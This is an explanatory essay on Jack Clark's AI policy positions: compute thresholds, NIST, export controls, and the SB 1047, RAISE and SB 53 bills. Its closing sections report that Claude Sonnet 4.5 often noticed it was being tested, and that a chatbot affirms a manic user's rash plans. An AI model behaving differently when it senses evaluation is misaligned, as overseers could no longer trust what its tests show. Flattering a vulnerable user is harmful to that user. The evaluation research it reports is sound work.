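# Jack Clark's AI policy posts and essays on X, 2023 to 2025

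## Who is Jack Clark, and what did he want governments to do about AI?

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, and ran its policy work until 2026. He began as a technology journalist, covering distributed systems, quantum computers and AI research for outlets such as *The Register* and *Bloomberg Businessweek*. He joined OpenAI in 2016, became its policy director, and left in 2020 to help start Anthropic. *About*, the biography on his website, also lists a founding role in Stanford's AI Index, which tracks the field in yearly reports, and a seat on the US government's National AI Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024. He also writes Import AI, a newsletter that comments on new research and usually closes with a short science fiction story. It has more than 100,000 readers a week, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a profile by the ITU, the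 UN's telecommunications agency. In March 2026 Anthropic announced that Clark would become its Head of Public Benefit and lead the Anthropic Institute, a research group on AI's effects on society. Sarah Heck took over public policy, including transparency and export controls. Clark still held his new title in September 2026, when NPR covered his views in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026).

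Clark's opinions carry different weight depending on where he published them. His posts on X, as @jackclarkSF, are a sentence or a paragraph long and in his own name. His essays in Import AI are also personal, but they have room for doubts, which he includes. A company position, such as a comment to a federal agency or the endorsement of a bill, commits Anthropic. His views and the company's can overlap. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, the California law on safety disclosures, it said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, and Clark made the same point on X that month. Early on, Anthropic had few public positions to compare with his. Answering a question on the forum LessWrong in 2023, Clark admitted that "we haven't spent much time publicly explaining what we're up to".

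Many of the posts survive only because somebody copied them. The programmer Simon Willison saved one from March 2025, in which Clark promised that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright about our views on AI". Willison (2025) added that he tends to ignore such statements from labs that are raising money and trying to influence US policy, but takes Clark more seriously because of the newsletter. Copies also lose their dates. *Jack Clark*, an archived passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, recommends a thread of "spicy takes" by Clark and calls him very knowledgeable, though his perspective differs somewhat from the blogger's. This was probably an earlier thread than the one Clark posted in the same format in August 2022, because the passage describes the researcher Paul Christiano as about to found the Alignment Research Center, which he did in 2021.

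### The 2022 thread

On 6 August 2022 Clark offered his followers one "spicy take about AI policy" for every like. He posted about eighty (Clark, 2022), including rough versions of most of the arguments he made over the next three years.

Clark often wrote about measurement. He wrote that governments mostly do not know how much they spend on AI, and that "You can't manage what you can't measure." He also wrote that officials were making rules no existing technology could enforce, because they assumed someone could already accurately measure qualities such as a system's fairness. He claimed to spend 30% of his life turning figures from research papers into graphs, because he believed that numbers persuade policymakers and rhetoric makes them stop listening.

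Clark was blunter about power: "AI costs money. Companies have money. Therefore companies build AI." He thought most talk of democratising the technology was public relations that ignored this. He saw the same advantage in his own field, policy, where companies can pay people to attend every meeting and slowly shift which opinions count as respectable. That is hard for anyone who isn't paid to do it. He added that many corporate policy teams spend their time steering governments' attention away from the area where progress is happening.

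Clark also wrote that attempts to control AI invite a counter-reaction, and he contrasted the content filters on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E with Stable Diffusion, the open rival that followed. He thought the most robust ways to reduce AI risk seemed to require the US and China to share everything they knew about capabilities, and someone to monitor the software on every computer, which he called "pretty hard to do".

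Clark's thread offers no evidence beyond his own experience, and his claim about what "the vast majority" of policy people care about is impossible to check. It is valuable as testimony against interest, because an executive at an AI company was telling the public that companies like his had too much influence over the rules.

### Compute

If governments need something to measure, the obvious candidate is compute, the computing power that goes into training or running an AI system. Engineers often count it as a total number of arithmetic operations, and for the training of a language model a simple formula gets close:

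operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) are used to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion), a bit more than a third of a common legal threshold, 10^26. SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined that threshold with a training cost above $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, the cost condition raises the effective threshold. Once 10^26 operations cost only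 $50 million, a developer would have to use more than twice as many for the bill to apply.

A compute threshold appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, whereas nobody can say in advance what a model will be able to do. The chips are also physical objects from a handful of suppliers, and only a few companies can afford enough of them. But compute is only a proxy for ability. A better algorithm gets more ability from the same number of operations, and the threshold doesn't account for this.

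### Testing, NIST and a register of training runs

Clark's first requests to Congress were modest. In September 2022, he told a Senate committee that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold since the early 2010s, and that universities had dropped out of frontier research as a result (Clark, 2022, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). He wanted a public computing resource so that academics could work near the frontier, public testbeds for checking AI systems, and a larger role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets measurement standards.

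His best argument for NIST was a case where this had already worked. Outside researchers found that commercial face recognition systems were biased, in a study named Gender Shades. NIST then rebuilt its own test of such systems to report results by demographic group. Nobody needed a new regulator or a licence for that, and vendors and buyers both got a number they could use. Clark suggested that NIST send out fact-finding teams to discover where tests were most lacking. (He had an Anthropic model write the testimony's conclusion, and said so in a footnote.)

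In April 2023 Anthropic asked Congress for an extra $15 million for NIST's AI work. In June, in a comment to the Commerce Department, it proposed a confidential register in which developers would tell their own governments, before starting a large training run, what kind of model they were building, on what hardware, when they expected to finish and what their safety plans were. Unlike licensing, registration gives the government no power to refuse a run. In July Clark briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI and again urged governments to develop ways to test systems for dangerous capabilities and flaws.

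President Biden's executive order that October created something like the register by requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Second thoughts

Clark expressed more uncertainty in his newsletter than his company did in its filings. In mid-2024, he wrote in *Import AI 377* that he spends a lot of the newsletter "being confused (#337) and/or unsure (#375) in public", partly because so many people in AI policy sounded confident about things they had not thought through. The numbers refer to earlier issues.

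The first, *Import AI 337* (Clark, 2023), from August 2023, lists things that puzzled him. It begins with whether a few large companies or many small ones should develop AI. People who worry most about safety tend to want fewer developers, while people who worry about concentrated power want more, and he was drawn to both views. He thought AI safety was a real problem because he had often seen systems behave in confusing ways, and the methods for aligning and inspecting them seemed juvenile compared with their abilities. Yet he noticed that the more certain people were of doom, the more comfortable they became with authoritarian remedies, and he kept asking himself whether there were "other ways to increase the safety of the ecosystem".

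He also doubted that governments could govern AI by controlling compute, only two months after his company had proposed registering large training runs. Much of AI governance assumes that frontier models need a vast number of chips in one carefully designed cluster. Researchers were finding ways to train on mixed hardware in distant places, to store a model's numbers at lower precision, and to adapt existing models very cheaply. He wrote that nobody had much sense of how far this could go. Some evidence came by April 2025, when Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 409* that the startup Prime Intellect had begun training a 32-billion-parameter model over the internet, with 18 contributors across America, Australia and Northern Europe. He had predicted a run of that size by that month. The model was still less than a tenth the size of Llama 3.1, so the frontier remained in the big clusters,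 but regulators now had reason to watch the gap they rely on.

In June 2024, Clark got into trouble for an essay in *Import AI 375* that looked back at GPT-2 (Clark, 2024). He had been at OpenAI in 2019 when it announced the language model with warnings about fake news, impersonation and spam, and at first released only part of it. Five years later, Clark judged that all of these misuses had happened, but later than he had expected, with much better systems, and with less effect. The most disruptive use was probably low-grade text produced for money, which OpenAI had not listed. He suspected that holding the model back had backfired by provoking others to build and release copies.

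Then he did some arithmetic. GPT-2 cost perhaps $50,000 to train in 2019; call it $100,000 to be safe. By 2024 the same training cost about $250, or $500 after the same doubling. That is a 200-fold fall, nearly threefold each year. "You cannot control a technology which gets more than a hundred times cheaper" in half a decade, he concluded. (At the same pace, a model that costs $100 million today would cost half a million dollars in five years.)

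From this Clark argued that policy is a ratchet. People who know a technology can often foresee what kind of harm it will do, but they are bad at predicting its timing, extent and severity. A policy designed around one frightening forecast inherits those errors. It also tends to grant an agency a lot of power, and governments do not give power back, so whatever they receive today is "the floor of their power in the future". An overreaction is therefore permanent, while a government that has done too little can do more later. So Clark wanted to push for a few measures that would be good in every plausible future: public measurement of what AI can do, money for NIST, and third-party testing. He said he was increasingly at odds with proposals for licences to develop AI, a worldwide pause, burdens on open models and new compliance bureaucracies. As a warning, he cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission,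 which appears to have discouraged reactor building.

The argument assumes that too much regulation is harder to undo than too little, and both parts of that assumption can be challenged. Governments do sometimes give power back. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had set American air fares for decades, and Biden's reporting rule for training runs lasted less than fifteen months. Doing too little can be corrected later only if the harm is reversible. For anyone who thinks that advanced AI might kill or disempower everybody, underregulation could also be impossible to undo, with much worse results, and waiting for good measurements could mean waiting too long. Clark recognized this. He wrote that if the technology kept scaling as he expected, "it may be necessary to take significant regulatory actions", but he complained that nobody had properly accounted for the drawbacks.

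Advocates of stronger rules read the essay as a retreat. *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?*, a June 2024 post on LessWrong, accused Anthropic's "public communications lead" of again warning about overregulation and making necessary measures harder to discuss. It names neither Clark nor the essay, though the timing fits. The post also included the charges that Anthropic's policy team had advocated for roughly nothing "beyond voluntary commitments and optional model evaluations", and that the company had joined TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 1047. The post agreed that some proposals went too far, but drew a "sharp contrast" between those and SB 1047. The stronger version of the complaint is therefore that a leading company's policy chief chose to warn about licences and global pauses while a fairly narrow bill was before the California legislature.

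The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had run its own list of criticisms of Anthropic. A reader of its newsletter replied that Clark had backed other policies in the same essay, and that belonging to TechNet did not mean agreeing with all its positions. The first point is correct, as the passages on NIST and third-party testing show, but it doesn't fully answer the charge. Everything Clark said he was still confident about concerned gathering information, and his examples did not include the register of training runs, which Anthropic had wanted a year earlier.

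By spring 2025 Clark was writing about the officials who have to act on AI. He published an essay called "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult" in *Import AI 410*. Eschatology is the doctrine of last things, and the title refers to policy advocates who believe AI could end the world. Clark asked readers to imagine a senior official dealing with a land war in Europe, a trade crisis and terrorism briefings, who then meets an earnest young expert with a PhD saying that something like a god will arrive in two years. In the essay, the official has four kinds of options. Export controls enrage a huge industry. Building expertise in government takes staff and money from other causes. Voluntary commitments mean bargaining with companies that have more people and better information, and if the talks succeed, critics will say the companies captured the official. Legislation uses up political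 favours, and companies will fight it or try to bend it to their advantage. An official who does all four will have delayed a disaster that most voters never believed in, and the expert will say it was the bare minimum.

The essay is sympathetic and often funny, but it makes no recommendations. It explains why Clark kept proposing small measures even though he thought the stakes were enormous. He still doubted the forecasts, and he had also come to doubt that a political system could take large measures based on them.

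### Chips and transparency

Export controls were the one expensive policy Anthropic asked for. Clark had called AI "a genuine competition among nations" in the 2022 thread, and his Senate testimony that year described how closely Chinese laboratories followed American ones. Huawei, for example, published the first public replication of OpenAI's GPT-3 eleven months after the original paper. No X post setting out his case for chip controls has turned up, so the detailed argument here is Anthropic's. In April 2025 the company backed the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and asked for tighter limits and more money for enforcement. Anthropic argued that China could not yet make comparable chips in quantity and that smugglers were evading the rules, in one case by hiding processors in a fake pregnancy bump.

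Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, called these stories "tall tales" and said American firms should compete instead of trying to win through regulators. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a better argument in May 2025. He said the controls had failed on their own terms, because Nvidia had lost much of its Chinese market and Chinese firms now had a strong reason to build a replacement. Clark's newsletter had reported some evidence for this a few weeks earlier, in an item on a model that Huawei had trained on more than 8,000 of its own Ascend chips.

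Whether Clark or Huang is right depends largely on when powerful AI arrives. In a March 2025 interview with Politico, which Willison also excerpted, Clark said he expected powerful AI systems by late 2026 or early 2027. If so, the number of good chips each country has in those two years matters more than the fact that controls speed up a Chinese industry that matures in the 2030s. The longer those systems take to arrive, the stronger Huang's point becomes. The case for chip controls therefore rests on the kind of dated forecast that Clark had warned against in 2024, and the controls give the government a good deal of power over a large industry. Clark does not seem to have addressed this tension.

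Anthropic's transparency framework of July 2025 fits the ratchet argument far better. It would require the companies that train the most capable models to write a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including models that help with biological or chemical weapons or act against their developers' intentions. The companies would have to publish the plan and a summary of their tests of each model, and lying about following the plan would be illegal. Models would not need government approval, and the government would not tell anyone what to build. No post by Clark on the framework has turned up either.

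To spare small companies, Anthropic suggested exempting developers below a size cutoff, such as annual revenue on the order of $100 million or annual research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion. It offered both figures as starting points for discussion, to be revised over time. Neither is based on compute, so a large company would not become exempt just by training its models with less compute. Anthropic's own revenue was already in the billions, so the rules would have applied to it immediately. They would not have been very strict, though, because a developer could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

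## What did he say about the state bills SB 1047, RAISE and SB 53?

Clark also wanted state AI laws to go no further than requiring transparency. In 2024 and 2025 he commented on X on three frontier AI bills: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. All three applied only to developers with very large training runs and required a written plan for avoiding catastrophes. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but SB 53 has no such ban.

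| | SB 1047 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as passed in June 2025) | SB 53 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with over 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million | Developers using over 10^26 operations; full duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Safety plan, no release at unreasonable risk | Published safety plan, public report on each new model |
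| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation |
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Signed September 2025 |

### SB 1047

Of the three bills, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 had the strictest requirements for developers. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the text in AGORA's database of AI legislation, required a developer to protect a model against theft and be able to shut it down completely before training began. The developer also had to publish a plan for avoiding "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. An outside auditor would check compliance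 every year. For a model that cost $100 million in compute, the largest fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and only if the violation had done harm or put public safety in imminent danger.

That last condition was close to something Anthropic had asked for. In July 2024 the company took the position "support if amended", meaning it did not yet support the bill. In its letter, as summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, Anthropic objected to "pre-harm enforcement", which means penalising a company for inadequate precautions before any harm has occurred. It also wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division (a new state agency), identity checks on customers who buy huge amounts of cloud computing, and any mention of criminal penalties or perjury. The objection to a new agency fits the ratchet argument Clark had published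 a month earlier.

In mid-August an Assembly committee dropped the division and considerably narrowed enforcement before harm occurs. It kept the cloud checks and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic thought too short. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It said the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this".

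The company liked that the bill required developers to tell the truth about their safety plans, since nothing then stopped them from misleading the public. It also liked that the bill tied a developer's legal liability for a disaster to the quality of its plan, which gave companies a reason to write a good one. It still worried that the bill could lead to overreach, because an existing state agency would set binding rules for auditors and the Attorney General could ask a court to intervene before any harm had occurred.

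Clark shared the letter on X and added that it "isn't an endorsement but rather a view of the costs and benefits" (quoted in McKay's *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill*). Many readers still took it as an endorsement. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Anthropic had "cautiously supported" the bill, and Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill* (2024) listed the company among the supporters.

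Others noticed that the subject line of Anthropic's letter to the governor had only the bill's number and Wiener's name. People who write to him about a bill normally put "support" or "oppose" there so his staff can sort the letters. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' policy advocacy, counted the company as neutral. He argued that someone who finds a bill only slightly better than nothing might sensibly prefer to wait for a better one.

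Clark said Anthropic was neutral on the bill, so formally that is the right reading. But a governor can only sign or veto, and a company that tells him the bill's benefits probably exceed its costs is leaning towards a signature. Anthropic could easily have made its position clearer.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". Clark posted the same day, too late to affect the decision, that the final version was "not perfect" but "a promising first step", according to KQED's *California Blinks*. This was more favorable than his comment in August. The bill's campaigners encouraged followers to share the September post, along with others.

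### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with the votes of nearly every Democrat and most Republicans. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, the bill's sponsor, Assembly Member Alex Bores, compared it to the state's cybersecurity laws. He argued that if one developer tests a model for six months and a rival launches after three, the first will cut its testing next time, so the law has to set a minimum for everyone. Developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents, and hold back any model that their own tests showed to be unreasonably dangerous.

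Clark responded in a thread on X that Anthropic had no official position on the bill and had given feedback on it, as it does on many bills, but still had concerns. Bores replied publicly that he found several of those concerns misleading.

Clark's first complaint was that some key definitions were so broad or unclear that a company would struggle to know how to comply. The law professor Peter Salib's *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025) answers this complaint, though he was addressing a different critic. He wrote that all laws contain some vague terms, and that a flexible standard has advantages when nobody yet knows the best precautions. Anthropic should have found this argument persuasive, since it had spent a year asking legislators not to prescribe methods, and a law that leaves the methods open has to use words like "reasonable". Governor Kathy Hochul, however, sided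 with Clark, complaining when she signed the bill that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

Clark also thought that 72 hours was too short for reporting a "safety incident", especially with such a broad definition, and that companies would report too much and lose sight of the big problems. Bores said that New York's financial firms already have 72 hours to report a cyber incident, and that the first report could be brief. That defends the deadline well, but it doesn't address the definition. Banks can usually recognise a break-in, whereas SB 1047's list of incidents had included a model doing something no user had requested, if that demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe. Engineers could disagree for weeks about whether an event met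 that test.

Clark also said it was unclear whether RAISE would let a company correct a fault in its safety plan before the state took action. Bores thought a guaranteed right to do so would make enforcement by the Attorney General "effectively toothless", because a company could ignore the law until somebody noticed, then fix the fault and pay nothing. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed three months later, doesn't give companies a general right to correct faults either.

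Clark warned that the RAISE Act could lead to multi-million dollar fines for "minor, technical violations". Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* also quotes him calling this "a real risk to smaller companies". Bores called the warning scaremongering. He said that courts typically keep the largest fines for severe violations, and that the bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing for final training runs.

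Suppose a startup spends $20 million on the compute to train its model. The RAISE Act as passed would not apply to it, since even $100 million would not exceed the Act's spending threshold. The startup would not have to give the state a plan or reports, and it could not be fined.

Bores was right on this point. Clark's worry makes sense only for a much bigger company, such as one that has spent $110 million on compute and has hardly any revenue. A $10 million fine would hurt that company badly but would barely affect Google. So the warning is defensible if "smaller" means smaller than Google. Few readers would have taken it that way, because the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, was telling Hochul that the bill would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups. Ten months earlier, Anthropic had told Newsom that SB 1047, which had the same $100 million cutoff, would largely exempt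 smaller players.

The RAISE Act became law in a weaker form. Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of it, which led to a stalemate with the legislature, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed it on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it to resemble California's law. In March 2026 she signed the amendments, which define a large developer as one with revenue above $500 million and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The company with the $110 million model and no revenue would no longer count as a large developer.

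Clark did not get everything he had asked for. The RAISE Act still has the 72-hour deadline, according to 張's Chinese-language news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026), which adds that Anthropic and OpenAI both came to support the law. New York's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce it in November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

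### SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on them. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and it may not make materially false statements about any of this. The bill protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger.

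The bill became milder on its way through the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed Wiener's concessions to opponents: he had dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Several trade groups, including TechNet, still opposed the bill or demanded further changes. Critics had faulted Anthropic a year earlier for being a member of TechNet.

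Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments, and was the first large AI company to do so. Clark, who preferred a federal standard, announced the endorsement on X and called the bill a solid blueprint for governing AI without one. Anthropic said it endorsed the bill because powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also wanted later rules to require more detail about tests and to let regulators update requirements as the technology changed.

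SB 53 addresses most of Clark's complaints about RAISE. It has a longer reporting deadline, lower fines and a narrower definition of an incident, and it exempts companies with little revenue from most of its duties. The biggest change from SB 1047 is that the state no longer judges whether a developer's precautions are good enough. SB 1047 would have required reasonable care and banned the release of a model that failed that standard. Under SB 53, a developer sets and publishes its own standard and is held accountable for breaking it.

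Anthropic explained the change differently, saying that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the earlier attempt. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that he'd had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because complying with "all these precise tests" would have been too rigid. But the final text of SB 1047 required developers to describe their own testing procedure and didn't list precise tests. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic had praised the bill for leaving the details of the safety plan up to companies. The criticism fits the early drafts, which included an agency to issue guidance, much better than the bill Newsom vetoed, though that bill's auditing rules might have become prescriptive later.

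### Preemption and the ten-year ban

Clark ended his RAISE thread by wishing for "a single rule for the country". Congress could create one through preemption. A valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. SB 1047 had a clause under which it would yield to federal law, and SB 53 similarly puts state law above local law by blocking cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models.

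A higher government usually replaces the rules it removes, but in the spring of 2025 House Republicans proposed to block most state AI regulation for ten years without setting any federal safety standard. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pushed for the moratorium, while Anthropic opposed it. Amodei argued in *The New York Times* that ten years was far too long for a technology that changes this quickly, and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

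Clark's opposition to the moratorium is compatible with his wish for one national rule, because the moratorium would have removed state laws without the federal replacement he wanted. He had written in his thread that Anthropic would keep working on state bills as long as there was nothing at the federal level. His preference for "a federal standard" leaves open how strong a federal law must be before it is worth giving up the state ones.

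Republicans in Congress tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, eight days before Hochul signed RAISE, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of a "minimally burdensome" national standard (Skadden, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*). The 2026 drafts offered more in exchange for preemption. A bipartisan House proposal would have overridden state laws for only three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft combined preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That power would go well beyond anything in SB 53.

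State laws on frontier AI have mostly been similar so far, which weakens the usual argument for preemption, that fifty different sets of rules would be unworkable. Salib predicted in June 2025 that other states would probably copy a well-drafted safety law because that is easier than writing an incompatible one. New York rewrote its bill to resemble California's, and Illinois has since passed a law based on the same elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The deadlines and registration rules still differ, which creates extra legal work for companies but is hardly a reason to have no state laws at all.

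### Was Clark too soft?

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk criticized Clark and Anthropic for their positions on regulation. Stein-Perlman wrote in 2025 that Clark mostly argued that regulation was premature or should not be burdensome, and that Anthropic basically opposed anything stronger than transparency, though he considered its policy advocacy better than its rivals'. Mikhail Samin, another safety advocate, was much harsher about the RAISE thread. He accused Anthropic of opposing and misrepresenting the bill, saw no good theory of how the company could do that and still make AI safer, and told the employees working to make its models more capable to stop.

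Anthropic's own letter about SB 1047 provides the best evidence for this critique. The company wrote that any law on frontier AI needed transparency, incentives that make safety plans effective, and as little collateral damage as possible. It warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. To address this, it suggested stronger liability, private regulators or insurance rules. It also expected that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years.

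Ten months later, Clark wrote that state proposals should be "narrowly focused on transparency". SB 53 does fine companies for breaking their own promises, but a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any large developer it covers. So Anthropic had stopped insisting on something it used to call essential, while the company estimated that the danger it was meant to prevent was getting closer.

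The best reply is that the stronger bills kept failing. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had real liability, and Hochul insisted on rewriting RAISE, which banned unreasonably dangerous releases. The larger companies were also lobbying for a ten-year ban on state laws. A company that wanted any law therefore had good reason to back the one that could pass. Published plans and incident reports may later give legislators the evidence for a tougher one.

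This is a convincing defence of the SB 53 endorsement, but a weaker one of the RAISE thread. The legislature had already passed RAISE, and Hochul had yet to decide whether to sign, weaken or veto it, so public doubts from the AI company best known for worrying about safety were unlikely to make the bill stronger. Salib's test for critics of such bills was whether they could describe a better law and had reason to expect Congress to pass one. Clark could roughly describe one, but Congress was debating the moratorium, and the version of SB 53 that Anthropic endorsed was still three months away.

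## What did the October 2025 talk on optimism and fear argue?

About a month after Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Clark gave a speech at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, California, about why AI frightened him. He published the text in *Import AI 431* on 13 October 2025 as "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" (Clark, 2025). On X he reduced it to two graphs, which Ingram describes in *Should we be afraid of AI?*. One showed scores on coding tasks rising to about 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released in September. The other showed how often Anthropic's models appeared to notice that they were being tested, which was under 4% of the time for an Opus model and about 12% for Sonnet 4.5. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #138 Part 2*, quotes Clark calling the essay his attempt to "grapple with these two empirical facts" and reports that everyone at The Curve liked the speech.

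### From more compute to fear

The speech begins with a child who sees threatening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark said that humanity is now in the child's position, but when we turn on the light we see real creatures, which are the AI systems of today and the near future. He said that many people badly want to believe these creatures are only clothes, and that some are spending a lot of money to spread that belief. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and explained what he meant largely through his own career.

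In 2012 a neural network easily won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, using more data and compute than anyone had before. AlphaGo later beat the world's best Go player after practising for the equivalent of thousands of years. Clark then joined OpenAI and watched larger amounts of compute do the same for language models. After a decade of this he could see no technical obstacle ahead. That is the optimism of the title. Clark's technology optimist is someone who expects AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can, to be possible and perhaps close, so the word says little about whether it will turn out well. (He was also optimistic about controlling AI, but "success isn't certain".)

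Clark said that developers grow AI systems more than they make them. Engineers choose the data, the model's size and the training method. Training then sets billions of parameters that nobody wrote or can fully interpret, so developers have to test a finished model to find out what it can do. Clark compared this to a hammer factory where one day a hammer comes off the line and says it is a hammer.

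A system that grows like this may pursue something its makers never wanted. Clark gave the example of a friend who, during manic episodes, announces that he will sell everything he owns or go and work in Antarctica. Clark tells him to sleep on it and call tomorrow, but a chatbot is liable to tell him he's absolutely right. Clark said developers can't quite get AI to respond appropriately even in this case.

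Clark also said that AI had begun to help build its successors. A few years earlier it had been useless for developing AI, then it had made programmers slightly faster, and by 2025 it was improving "bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy and agency". He asked where it would be in one or two years. He said a system that helps design its successor and is increasingly self-aware would surely eventually think about how it might want to be designed. AI did not do this yet, he said, but he could not rule out that it would.

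Clark argued that fear is the reasonable response to all this, and he proposed making AI companies share more information. He wanted people in AI to spend less time arguing for particular disaster scenarios and more time listening to labour groups, religious leaders and the public. He said people who worry about jobs should force companies to share economic data, people who worry about mental health or children's safety should force them to monitor for harm and share the results, and people who worry about misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) should force them to publish details. Only the last of these demands was in Anthropic's July framework, which dealt with catastrophic risks. Clark expected a crisis that would help politicians justify more drastic measures, and he wanted the data to exist by then. His request is modest given how serious his fears are, but it fits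 his ratchet argument.

### The evidence from Sonnet 4.5

Clark's newest evidence was what he called situational awareness, meaning behaviour showing that an AI system recognises what it is or that it is in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5, which reports its safety tests, describes an automated auditor, an AI that runs a model through hundreds of scenarios to see whether the model will misbehave. In about 13% of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused to go along or pointed out that something looked like a test. In one, a simulated user kept stating a strong opinion and then switching to the opposite one as soon as the model offered some nuance. Sonnet 4.5 replied that people don't change their minds like that and that it thought the user was testing it.

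Two outside groups found the same trend in an early version of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model mentioned being in an evaluation, unprompted, 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for deception, put the rate of unambiguous references to being evaluated at 58%, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. The two groups' rates differ because they used different scenarios, and the institute warned that its figures do not show how often this happens in normal use.

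These findings are less unsettling than Clark's image of a talking hammer. Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of being tested much more often than earlier models, but when the institute asked it directly whether a situation was a test or real use, it did about as well as they had. Anthropic suspected that its safety training had come to cover situations similar to the tests, and noted that a human reader would have found most of these scenarios suspicious too. Clark first said only that the model sometimes seemed to act "as though it is aware that it is a tool". Later in the speech he used the phrase "increasingly self-aware", which goes well beyond what the system card reports.

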